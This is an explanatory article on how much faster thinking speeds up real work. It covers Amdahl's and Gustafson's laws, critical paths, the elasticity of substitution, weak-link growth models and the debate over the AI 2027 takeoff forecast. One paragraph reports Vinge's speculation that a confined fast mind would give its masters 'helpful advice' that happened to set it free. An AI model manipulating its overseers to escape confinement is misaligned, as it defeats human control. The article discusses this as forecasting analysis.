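# How much faster thinking speeds up real work: thought-bound and world-bound tasks

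## What is the difference between thought-bound and world-bound work?

Thought-bound work is limited by how fast someone can reason, read, write or decide. World-bound work is limited by experiments, data collection, other people or physical processes. Proving a theorem is almost entirely thought-bound and maturing a cheese is almost entirely world-bound, but most research, engineering and planning mixes the two. Faster thinking shortens only the thinking, so the mix affects how much a much faster mind could accomplish. This question comes up mostly in forecasts about artificial intelligence, where writers have long imagined minds like ours running thousands or millions of times faster than the brain.

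Drug development mixes thought-bound and world-bound work. The team is thinking when it reads what others have found about a disease, picks a protein to act on, proposes molecules, designs studies, interprets the results and writes the application for approval. Between these steps, it waits for experiments, since cells and mice respond to a compound at the pace of their own biology. It also waits for trial data, because enough patients must enrol, and enough of them must get better or worse, before anyone can tell the drug from a placebo. Other delays come from people outside the team, such as ethics committees, regulators and suppliers, and from physical processes like synthesising a batch, shipping it, or storing it long enough to learn whether it spoils. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster would finish the reading on the first morning but would still have to wait for the results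 from the mice.

These kinds of waiting overlap a little, since an experiment is also a way of collecting data, and similar ones limit what faster computers can do. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) reviews what limits the value of ever faster computing. Sandberg thinks that once computation is fast, slow-arriving information is more likely to delay decisions. Large machinery also responds slowly to commands, and the slowest participant in any interaction sets the pace. He gives an example from programming, which looks like pure thought but can still involve waiting, because the time it takes to find bugs by testing grows with the average interval between failures. More testers can shorten the search, but where failures depend on users or on the surroundings, the interval may stay long however fast the program runs.

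The thought-bound share of a task, *f*, is the fraction of its calendar time, at human speed, that would shrink if thinking were faster. The thinking speed-up, *s*, is how many times faster than human speed the thinking is. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and for 30 of them all other work has to wait while someone thinks, so *f* is 0.3. If *s* is 365, those 30 days shrink to about two hours, and the project still takes a little over 70 days.

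The definition counts calendar time, not effort. If the chemist plans the next study while the current one runs, the planning adds nothing to *f*, because the study would have taken as long without it. A job that keeps someone thinking all day can therefore have a low thought-bound share. The share also depends on whose thinking has sped up. A referee's three weeks with a manuscript are waiting time for a lone fast author, but they would count as thinking time if the referee were equally fast. Sandberg suggests that this may lead fast systems to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with people.

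### Faster, more numerous or better

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between thinking faster, running more copies and thinking better, which discussions of powerful AI often conflate. He defined a speed superintelligence, as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

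Adding copies of a mind generally helps less than making one mind faster. Copies help only when the work can be split into parts and done in parallel, and they spend some of their time sharing what they have found. The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed would finish in a tenth of the time, assuming web pages also loaded ten times faster, while ten people at normal speed would barely beat one. The guide infers that a single fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, except possibly where the group benefits from its variety of knowledge and approaches.

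With today's language models, it is easy to confuse the speed of one line of reasoning with the total amount of reasoning done. These models produce text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and each token depends on all the ones before it. The speed of one line of reasoning therefore depends on how long each step takes, as the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains. The same hardware can serve many separate requests during a single step, so a data centre that produces as much text as a thousand researchers may be running many thinkers of moderate speed and no very fast one. A chip's clock speed doesn't determine thinking speed either, because one tick of a processor completes no useful unit of thought, even though Bostrom's chapter points to electronic components ten million times faster than neurons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar distinction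 between faster sequential computation and wider parallel computation, and lists the exact copying of a system, including its memories, as a further advantage. Here *s* always refers to a single line of reasoning.

Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" kind that he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of doggy living, would ever produce a human insight. He still argued that even the weak kind would be hard to confine. He thought a mind locked in a house with limited access to data, running a million times faster than its masters, would over years of its own time come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also guessed that such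 a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will serve one's goals. He classes a mind that excels at this as a quality superintelligence. Such a mind might need fewer experiments and so spend less time waiting for results, whereas a mind that is only faster starts out needing as much data as a human.

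Some proposed systems would surpass humans only in speed and numbers. Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think with the original person's judgment. An AI that imitated human reasoning step by step would likewise reach a skilled human's conclusions, mistakes included. Someone might prefer such a system because its reasoning stays familiar and a person can follow it. How much capability they give up depends on how much a large amount of human-quality thought can achieve in a short time, and therefore on how much of the work is thought-bound. Conversely, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* notes that an AI with hardware limited to human speed could still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking.

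*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom describes an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds up, but it depends on the work being intellectual. A thesis in pure mathematics might be finished in an afternoon, but one in cell biology would take longer because the experiments would have to wait for cells to grow.

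### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

That last point is central to *Thinkism*, an essay that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published on his blog The Technium in late 2008. *Thinkism* argues against the expectation that a smarter-than-human AI would transform the world almost at once. Kelly quotes a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more, and emails rush orders to laboratories. The parts of a self-assembling nanodevice arrive by courier two days later, which makes delivery the longest step even in this scenario.

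Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work, and he coined "thinkism" for the belief that thinking about a problem cleverly enough will solve it. He argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, because the literature does not contain the answer. The missing facts have to come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because no amount of intelligence speeds up the metabolism of the cell under study. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly grants that a computer could simulate a cell or an atom quickly, but someone must still check the simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. Without such experiments, equipment and checks, he argues, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not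 results". The argument applies equally to the trials in the drug example.

Kelly's argument combines two separate claims. The first is that thought cannot replace data, as in the collider example, and this would apply to any mind, however good. The second is that data arrive slowly. The second claim matters more for a mind of human quality running at high speed, because such a mind can design the right experiment as well as a skilled scientist can, but then has to wait for the data. The first claim is more contested. *Think Twice* (2013) replies that a better mind could run its experiments faster, run them in parallel and choose them more carefully.

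Kelly hopes that a super AI will significantly accelerate discovery, and he expects it to ask questions no human would, but he disputes that discoveries would come "instantly". It is hard to tell how much acceleration he thinks is possible, because he describes thought as "only part" of science, "maybe even a small part", and offers no measurement. In a shorter, undated version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds experience, imagination and perseverance to the things needed alongside intelligence. Of these, experience is the one a fast mind would most clearly have to wait for.

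### A year inside a day

The essayist Gwern asks what people would do with extra time if they could have it. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a sealed room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*. The door opens once a day, but a year passes inside between openings, so the occupants live 365 times as fast as the outside world. Gwern finds few good uses for the room, although one would expect scientists and companies to compete for access.

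Much of the trouble comes from the room being sealed. Researchers have only what they carried in, so a dead hard drive, a missing reagent or a question that one email would answer can hold them up for as long as a year. Research is also partly social, and a small group cut off from outside criticism can spend months on an error that a colleague would spot. The researchers also age a year for every year they spend in the room, so a person who went in to collect a dozen PhDs would come out middle-aged.

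Some work still has to happen outside the room. Gwern imagines Google sending its Android programmers in for the day. They return with a year's worth of patches, which the company must still test under real conditions, review and distribute to customers. He cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the unaccelerated part of a task limits how much the whole can speed up. The room is also less useful for computing than it seems, because 365 ordinary servers running for a day can replace one server doing a year's work in the room, unless each step of the calculation needs the result of the one before. The room is therefore mostly useful in races, where a head start is worth paying for. For example, a hedge fund might send in its analysts with a copy of the market data. Pure mathematicians could work there too, but they are seldom in enough of a hurry to justify the cost.

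In one respect the room is more powerful than a fast mind, because it speeds up everything inside it and not only thought. Wine and cheese would mature there in a day, and an experimenter who could keep primates fed in the room could watch them grow old within weeks.

In other respects an emulated mind is much better off than the prisoners, and Gwern argues that people who doubt the value of speed are often picturing the room without noticing. The emulation can ask the outside world its question and get an answer, though slowly. While it waits, it can switch to another task or, if it has none, slow itself down to normal speed. It can draw on outside resources, from the internet to the power stations and chip factories that keep it running, whereas the people in the room would have to bring their own food and electricity. It also does not age, so it could earn the dozen PhDs without losing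 its best years.

The connection is still painfully slow. At 365 times human speed, a one-second page load feels like just over six minutes. The other waits below come from the same multiplication.

| Delay on the calendar | As felt at 365 times human speed | As felt at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A web page loads in one second | 6 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| A colleague answers an email in an hour | 15 days | 14 months |
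| A cell culture grows for 12 hours | 6 months | 14 years |
| A courier delivers a parcel in two days | 2 years | 55 years |
| A study follows its patients for a year | 365 years | 10,000 years |

Bostrom illustrates the right-hand column with a teacup dropped by a friend, which the fast mind watches drift towards the carpet for several hours. That is a slight overestimate, since a one-metre fall takes just under half a second, or about 75 minutes at this speed. In that time the mind can order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. The cup still lands at the same moment, and the mind still has to wait for a courier to bring the replacement.

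The emulated chemist can finish more projects in a year by switching to a second disease while the mouse experiments on the first are running, but each project still takes as long as its experiments, so the drug would not reach patients any sooner. Gwern's comparison therefore works better against the sceptic who pictures a brain sealed in a box than against Kelly's argument about cells, which are just as slow for a mind with an internet connection. Gwern and Kelly could agree on nearly every example and still expect very different futures if they disagree about how much important work is thought-bound. Neither essay tries to measure that share.

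## How much does a whole task speed up when only its thinking does?

If you know what share of a task is thought-bound, you can calculate how much the whole task would speed up if thinking became faster. Computer engineers worked out the arithmetic for programs that only partly benefit from faster hardware. They use two rules that seem to contradict each other because they calculate different things. Amdahl's law gives the time needed for a fixed task, while Gustafson's law gives the amount of work that fits into a fixed period.

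### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl of IBM argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that running many processors together would speed up computing less than many engineers expected. They had been predicting for a decade that single processors were reaching their limits and that only this approach would bring large gains. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were what Amdahl called data management housekeeping, and this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to consist of steps that had to follow one another, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave a fifth of the original work as slow as before, which would limit the overall speedup to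 five times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

The paper contains no formula. What engineers now call Amdahl's law is a later restatement, and it covers any improvement to part of a process, whether the improvement comes from extra processors or from a faster mind. Microsoft's *Amdahl's Law* (2005), a post on one of the company's blogs, builds it by adding up two stretches of time. Suppose a task takes time T at human speed. Thinking fills *f*T of that and everything else fills (1 − *f*)T. If thinking runs *s* times faster, only the first stretch shrinks:

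new time = (1 − *f*)T + *f*T/*s*

The speed-up of the whole task, S, is the old time divided by the new time. T cancels out, which leaves:

S = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and S approaches 1/(1 − *f*) without ever reaching it.

Take a project of 100 days in which a team thinks for 40 days and waits for the other 60, with no overlap. A mind 30 times faster does the thinking in 32 hours, so the project takes 61.3 days, which is 1.63 times faster. At 1,000 times human speed the thinking takes just under an hour, but the 60 days of waiting remain, so faster thinking alone can't speed up the project by more than a factor of 1.67.

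The first tenfold increase in thinking speed brings most of the benefit, saving 36 days. Going from ten times to 30 times saves less than three more days, and all further increases together save about 32 hours. Cutting the waiting from 60 days to 50 would save far more than all the increases beyond tenfold.

The table gives the speed-up of the whole task for three thought-bound shares.

| Thought-bound share (*f*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 30 | *s* = 1,000 | Upper limit |
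|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 23 | 91 | 100 |

A very fast mind is therefore much more valuable than a moderately fast one only when almost all of the task is thinking. Thinking and waiting take equal time when *s* equals *f*/(1 − *f*), and at higher speeds waiting takes up most of the total time. That point is nine times human speed when *f* is 0.9 and 99 times when *f* is 0.99.

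The formula can also be turned round to find the share that a given speed-up requires:

*f* = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/*s*)

For a whole task to go ten times faster, *f* has to be at least 0.9 even if thinking takes no time at all. If thinking runs at 30 times human speed, *f* has to be at least 0.93, and at ten times human speed the task has to be all thinking.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) summarises two well-known forecasts of AI gains this large. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner envisions AI fitting a decade of research into a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a century of biological progress in five to ten years. If faster thinking alone had to produce these gains, the thought-bound share would have to be at least 0.9 for a tenfold gain and 0.95 for a twentyfold one. In biology, that would leave at most a tenth of the original time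 for work with cells, animals and patients. But Aschenbrenner also counts on hundreds of millions of AI agents, which could shorten some of the waits by running more experiments in parallel.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields, using guesses for the share of work that AI could speed up. He guesses perhaps 90% for pure mathematics, where a researcher can check some proofs in milliseconds, and 30% for commercial aviation, where manufacturers have to build prototypes, convince regulators and set up production lines. Those shares limit the overall speedup to ten times in mathematics and 1.4 times in aviation. The limit for mathematics is much more sensitive to errors in the guess. If the true share were 80%, the limit would fall to five times, and if it were 95%, it would rise to 20. An error of ten percentage points in the aviation share would change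 the limit only to 1.25 or 1.67 times.

### The critical path

Adding up everyone's thinking time can overestimate *f*. Suppose a team needs 40 days to design an experiment, 60 days to get a piece of equipment from a supplier, and 20 days to run a test once both are ready. If they order the equipment on the first day and design the experiment while they wait, the project takes 80 days. The design is finished 20 days before the equipment arrives, so the project would still take 80 days if the team could produce the design instantly.

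A project takes as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Faster thinking therefore shortens a project only if some of the thinking is on that path. Here the path consists of the order and the test. Nobody is waiting for the design, so *f* is zero. Adding up the three activities would give 120 days, a third of them thinking, and wrongly suggest a speed-up of up to 1.5 times.

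The critical path can also change as thinking speeds up. Suppose the supplier needs only 30 days. The design now takes longer than the equipment, and the project takes 60 days, 40 of them spent designing. Once the team can finish the design in 30 days, which requires thinking only a third faster than a human, everyone waits for the equipment. The project then takes 50 days, even if the thinking becomes a million times faster. The most the project can speed up is therefore 1.2 times, whereas Amdahl's law with a share of two-thirds would allow a threefold speed-up.

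Fast thinking helps more where other steps depend on it. If the supplier cannot start until the design is complete, the three steps run in sequence and take 120 days, of which an instant design saves 40. Teams often avoid such delays by ordering equipment before finishing the design, at the risk of ordering the wrong thing. A fast designer could finish the design first and still place the order on the first day. In the original 80-day project, this would remove the risk without saving any time.

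### Gustafson's law

In the 1980s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories ran simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. The parts of their programs that the processors could not share took up 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. With those percentages, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times. But Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,021 times for a simulation of stress in a beam, 1,020 times for surface waves and 1,016 times for unstable fluid flow.

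Gustafson explained the difference by how people use computers. Outside academic research, almost everyone who gets a much more powerful machine uses it to run a larger problem rather than to finish the same one sooner. They choose a finer grid or more time steps until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait. The processors can share most of the added work, while loading the program and reading in the data take about as long as before. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and let the problem grow. Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful*, raise the same objection to later predictions about chips with many processing cores.

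The derivation again adds up two stretches of time. Take a fixed period as the unit, and let *g* be the fraction of it that a fast mind spends thinking. The remaining 1 − *g* goes on waiting. A human doing the same work would wait just as long but would need *s* times as long for the thinking. The human's total, measured in periods, is the scaled speed-up, a formula that Gustafson credits to his colleague E. Barsis:

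scaled speed-up = (1 − *g*) + *g* × *s*

Suppose the 100-day project still has 60 days of experiments and 40 days of thinking, but a mind 30 times faster does the thinking. In those 40 days, it does as much thinking as a human would in 1,200 days. With the 60 days of experiments, a human would need 1,260 days to do the same work. The scaled speed-up is therefore 12.6, compared with 1.63 from Amdahl's law at the same thinking speed.

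Both figures are correct, but they describe different projects. The project in Amdahl's law contains 40 human days of thinking and takes 61.3 days once the thinking is sped up. The one in Gustafson's law contains 1,200 human days of thinking, which is 95% of the time a human would spend on it. Using that 95% as *f* in Amdahl's formula gives 12.6 again. Amdahl's law is the better guide for someone who needs one particular result as soon as possible, such as a patient waiting for a drug. Gustafson's is better for an institute that wants to learn as much as it can on a year's budget.

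The scaled speed-up measures the amount of thinking, not its value. Researchers running a simulation can almost always use a finer grid, but a team may have little use for three more years of thought about the same experiments. Some of that thought would help. The team could read all the relevant literature, check the analysis in several independent ways, or look for flaws in the design before starting a 60-day experiment. Finding one flaw that would have forced a repeat saves 60 days, which is more than any increase in thinking speed alone would save in this project. But if the extra thinking mostly produces new hypotheses, each may need its own experiment. The waiting then grows along with the thinking, and Gustafson's assumption that only the accelerated part grows no longer holds.

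AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Duraisamy recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of the company behind it, said it had done a billion years of PhD work in one year. Like the scaled speed-up, this figure compares the output with the time humans would have needed to produce it. But nobody would have paid for a billion years of PhD work to get those structures, so the output was presumably worth much less than the figure suggests. Duraisamy estimates that researchers had already spent about 100,000 PhD years producing the data that AlphaFold learned from.

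Demand can also limit the value of extra thinking. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to sell mathematical consulting to the world. He argues that it would not get rich, because the world wants very little mathematical consulting. Similarly, a fast mind that has done all the useful thinking on one project gains from its speed only if it has other projects to work on.

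### Why the thought-bound share changes

Liang describes Amdahl's law as "just algebra on the definition" of the part that does not speed up. The algebra cannot be wrong, but people often measure that part's share under old conditions and assume it will stay the same. Duraisamy cautions that the proportions in his own figures might change once AI passes some threshold.

Liang's own model has the same weakness. It describes people directing AI agents and assumes that a constant fraction of the decisions in any task are novel enough to need a human, so doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. Human effort grows in proportion to task size in all of Liang's simulations, but he acknowledges that this follows from his assumptions. If an agent learned during the task, so that the novel fraction fell in inverse proportion to the time spent, human effort would grow only with the logarithm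 of the task's size. Liang considers this the most likely way for his framework to fail.

People also move their effort when one kind of work gets faster. *Zebras Hate You For No Reason* (Sachs, 2017) illustrates this with a computer game about running a village of kittens. When one job speeds up, the player can move some of its workers to other jobs, so calculating the overall speedup from the old division of labour is misleading.

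The gain from faster thinking depends on what the remaining work is. Suppose a laboratory has four analysts and six technicians processing a steady stream of samples, and each group just keeps up with the other. If analysis becomes ten times faster and everyone stays in the same job, output does not change, because the technicians were already fully occupied. If most of the analysts retrain as technicians, output rises by a factor of 1.56, the figure in the table for a thinking share of 0.4 and a tenfold speed-up. To reach even Amdahl's figure, the laboratory has to move the time it saves to the slower work. It can do this when the slower work is done by technicians, but not when the delay is the time a cell culture takes to grow, which extra staff cannot shorten.

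People may also change the mix of what they produce. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, considered what an eightfold rise in code written by researchers at Anthropic implies about their overall productivity. The answer depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

If code is a poor substitute, the researchers will have moved time from coding to whatever now holds them up. They spend about a third as long coding as they used to, so coding must have become at least 23 times faster to yield eight times as much code. METR puts their overall gain in this case at 2.75 times. If code is a very good substitute, they will now spend nearly all their time coding. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from the extra time spent coding, so coding itself has sped up by less than eight times.

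The first case shows how far Amdahl's law can underestimate the overall gain. If the researchers had originally spent half their time on coding, a 23-fold speed-up in coding would make their work only 1.9 times faster overall under the law. METR's figure is higher because the law applies to a fixed mix of work, whereas researchers who can produce code faster can use more of it and get some benefit from the extra code.

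Changes in the mix of work also make a single productivity figure hard to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, discusses a fourfold gain linked to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. On one straightforward reading, the company would be just as happy without the model if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. A reply on Redwood Research's blog notes that these faster employees would still write less code than normal-speed employees using AI, and would spend more of their extra time on other things. In neither case would the company's projects necessarily finish in a quarter of the time.

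### When one bottleneck gives way to the next

In debates about AI forecasts, a common argument for slow progress is that removing one bottleneck only exposes another. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses Amdahl's law to question a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and predicts that progress will take substantially longer.

Which parts of a task stay slow depends on whether AI takes over some of the thinking or speeds up all of it. If AI takes over 99% of a research project and leaves 1% to people working at their usual pace, the project can go at most 100 times faster. A sped-up human-level AI avoids this particular limit because it does every kind of thinking faster, including the kinds it has no special talent for.

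The 60 days of waiting in the earlier project might consist of 30 days of laboratory work, 20 days of waiting for approval and ten days of delivery. Speeding up one step after another shows how successive bottlenecks affect the total.

| Improvement, added to those above it | Days for the whole project | Longest remaining step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Thinking, 40 days |
| Thinking 30 times faster | 61.3 | Laboratory, 30 days |
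| Laboratory work 10 times faster | 34.3 | Approval, 20 days |
| Approval 10 times faster | 16.3 | Delivery, 10 days |
| Delivery 10 times faster | 7.3 | Laboratory, 3 days |

There is always a next bottleneck, as the argument predicts, but removing it becomes more worthwhile as the project gets shorter. Faster laboratory work saves 27 days whether it comes before or after thinking speeds up. It would speed up the original project by 1.37 times, but it speeds up the project by 1.79 times once thinking is fast. Faster thinking therefore gives people a stronger reason to improve their laboratories and approval procedures. Amdahl noticed something similar in the history of computers. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the bottlenecks of his day, since the easy ones would already have gone, but that they had overcome earlier ones in turn.

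The argument is strongest against forecasts that rely on speed alone, because faster thinking directly produces only the first improvement in the table. The others require robots, money, new rules or better ideas about what to test. During the project's 60 days of waiting, a mind running at 30 times human speed could do the equivalent of 1,800 days of human thinking to look for such improvements. Some waits might come from habits or queues that a good plan could remove, but others, such as waiting for cells to grow, would be much harder to shorten.

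## Can better thinking make up for fewer experiments?

Amdahl's law treats the amount of waiting as fixed. In the 100-day project, the 60 days of experiments limited the speed-up to 1.67 times. But a team that plans its experiments more carefully may need fewer of them. If extra planning cut the experiments by a third, to 40 days, an infinitely fast mind would finish the project 2.5 times as fast. The benefit of faster thinking therefore depends partly on how many experiments it can replace.

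### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns the inputs of a process into its output. A standard choice is the constant-elasticity, or CES, function. Let *s* again be the speed of thinking and let *e* be the team's capacity for experiments, both set to 1 for a human team today. Output Y, also 1 today, is then:

Y = (*a* × *s*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *e*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

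The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average, and then undoes the power. The weight *a* measures how much thinking matters at the start, when 1% more thinking raises output by about *a* per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, the ratio of thinking to experiments in the cheapest mix rises by σ per cent. When σ is low, the scarcer input largely determines the output.

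If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with experiments unchanged the formula becomes Y = 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*). This is Amdahl's law with *a* in place of *f*. The law allows some substitution even though every project needs its full amount of both thinking and experiments, because a team that finishes its thinking early can start its next experiments sooner and so complete more projects in a year. If σ were zero, the time saved would be useless, as in the laboratory where the analysts got faster but nobody could help the technicians.

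If the elasticity σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how fast thinking becomes. The ceiling is Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − *a*), raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table assumes equal weights for thinking and experiments.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output at *s* = 30 | Output at *s* = 1,000 | Upper limit | Experiments still needed for today's output, with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 79% |
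| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 16 | 6% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 32 | None | As close to zero as you like |
| 2 | 10 | 266 | None | None |

The ceiling on output rises eightfold as the elasticity increases from 0.5 to 0.8. But a high ceiling is hard to reach. At an elasticity of 0.8, thinking has to run about 780 times faster than a human's before output reaches half the ceiling.

Small speed-ups give little evidence of which row applies. Doubling the speed of thinking raises output 1.33 times at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.39 times at 0.8 and 1.41 times at 1. Anyone measuring a real research team could easily mistake one elasticity for another, even though output can at most double at 0.5, however fast thinking gets, and has no limit at 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity for AI research from a decade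 of data on four AI companies.

### Weak links

Economists who study automation often assume an elasticity below 1 between the tasks that make up an economy. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes this assumption and explains that bottlenecks in the remaining human work therefore still matter even when machines become much more productive at everything else. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls such bottlenecks "weak links".

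Jones developed an early version of the argument with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and cause growth to explode, but that the sectors hardest to improve would keep growth bounded. The arithmetic is the same as for the research project. If software makes up 2% of an economy's output and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited free software would make that economy only 2% richer, because people would still need everything else.

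*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, within individual tasks in the United States, the productivity of machines has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The tasks still left to people are therefore weak links that increasingly hold back total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

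Jones reaches this conclusion even though he expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

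It is unclear how much of this applies to a sped-up human-level AI, which could choose hypotheses as well as a skilled scientist. Laboratories and supply chains would still hold it back. Economic history provides little evidence about how easily thought can replace these, because nobody has ever had a large supply of cheap, fast, human-quality thinking.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the forecasters who published AI 2027, the scenario of rapid AI progress mentioned earlier, in April 2025. Their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) estimates how much AI systems would speed up the research that produces better AI. It measures progress in software only, with computing power held almost constant.

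| Milestone | Speed-up of AI software research | Median time to the next milestone if only humans did the research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no delay |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best human researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than any human | 250 | 95 years |
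| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

The human-only times add up to well over a century, but in the forecast AI systems make the same progress in about a year. The software engineer Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups above 1,000-fold require nearly every detail of the research process to speed up. He listed activities that the forecast hardly discusses, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as twofold, so he argued that a projection of 2,000-fold leaves almost no room for anything to go wrong.

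Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagine that running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and that an AI is far better than people at choosing experiments but no better at running them. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. They argue that it could be larger, because each better-chosen experiment produces more progress. If choosing took no time and each experiment taught the researchers three times as much, progress would be six times faster. In the CES formula, learning three times as much from each experiment amounts to multiplying *e* by three.

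Newman replied that progress in AI research isn't simply the product of two factors, and good choices can't compensate for every slow activity. He also thought choosing experiments well was an advanced skill that AI systems would probably acquire long after learning to run them.

Commenters thought Newman was using Amdahl's law against the wrong part of the forecast. One argued that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, would surely do mathematics more than 1,000 times faster, because they could do every part of the work, however varied. Newman offered a counterexample in which AI gave little help with 1% of the work, limiting the speed-up to 100 times. But an AI that was only as good as people at that 1% and worked 30 times faster would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

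The disagreement was partly about definitions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an AI reaches each milestone only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough, so a superhuman AI researcher by definition has no weak thinking skill left to slow it down. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman agreed to withdraw his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone, but added that milestones defined this broadly might take longer to reach. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to accept and was unsure they were possible with a nearly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts.

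His remaining doubt is about the world-bound part of AI research, which is mostly waiting for computers to run experiments. A commenter on the follow-up responded by imagining a company with the same computers as OpenAI but with researchers who were 100 times slower, less able and fewer in number. It would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. If worse researchers can slow progress that much, the commenter argued, better ones should be able to speed it up.

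But speeding researchers up need not help as much as slowing them down hurts. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, making the researchers 100 times slower cuts output about 50-fold, while making them 100 times faster doesn't quite double it. The two effects are equal only at an elasticity of 1, where each is a factor of ten. The thought experiment shows that thinking matters to AI research today, which Newman hadn't denied.

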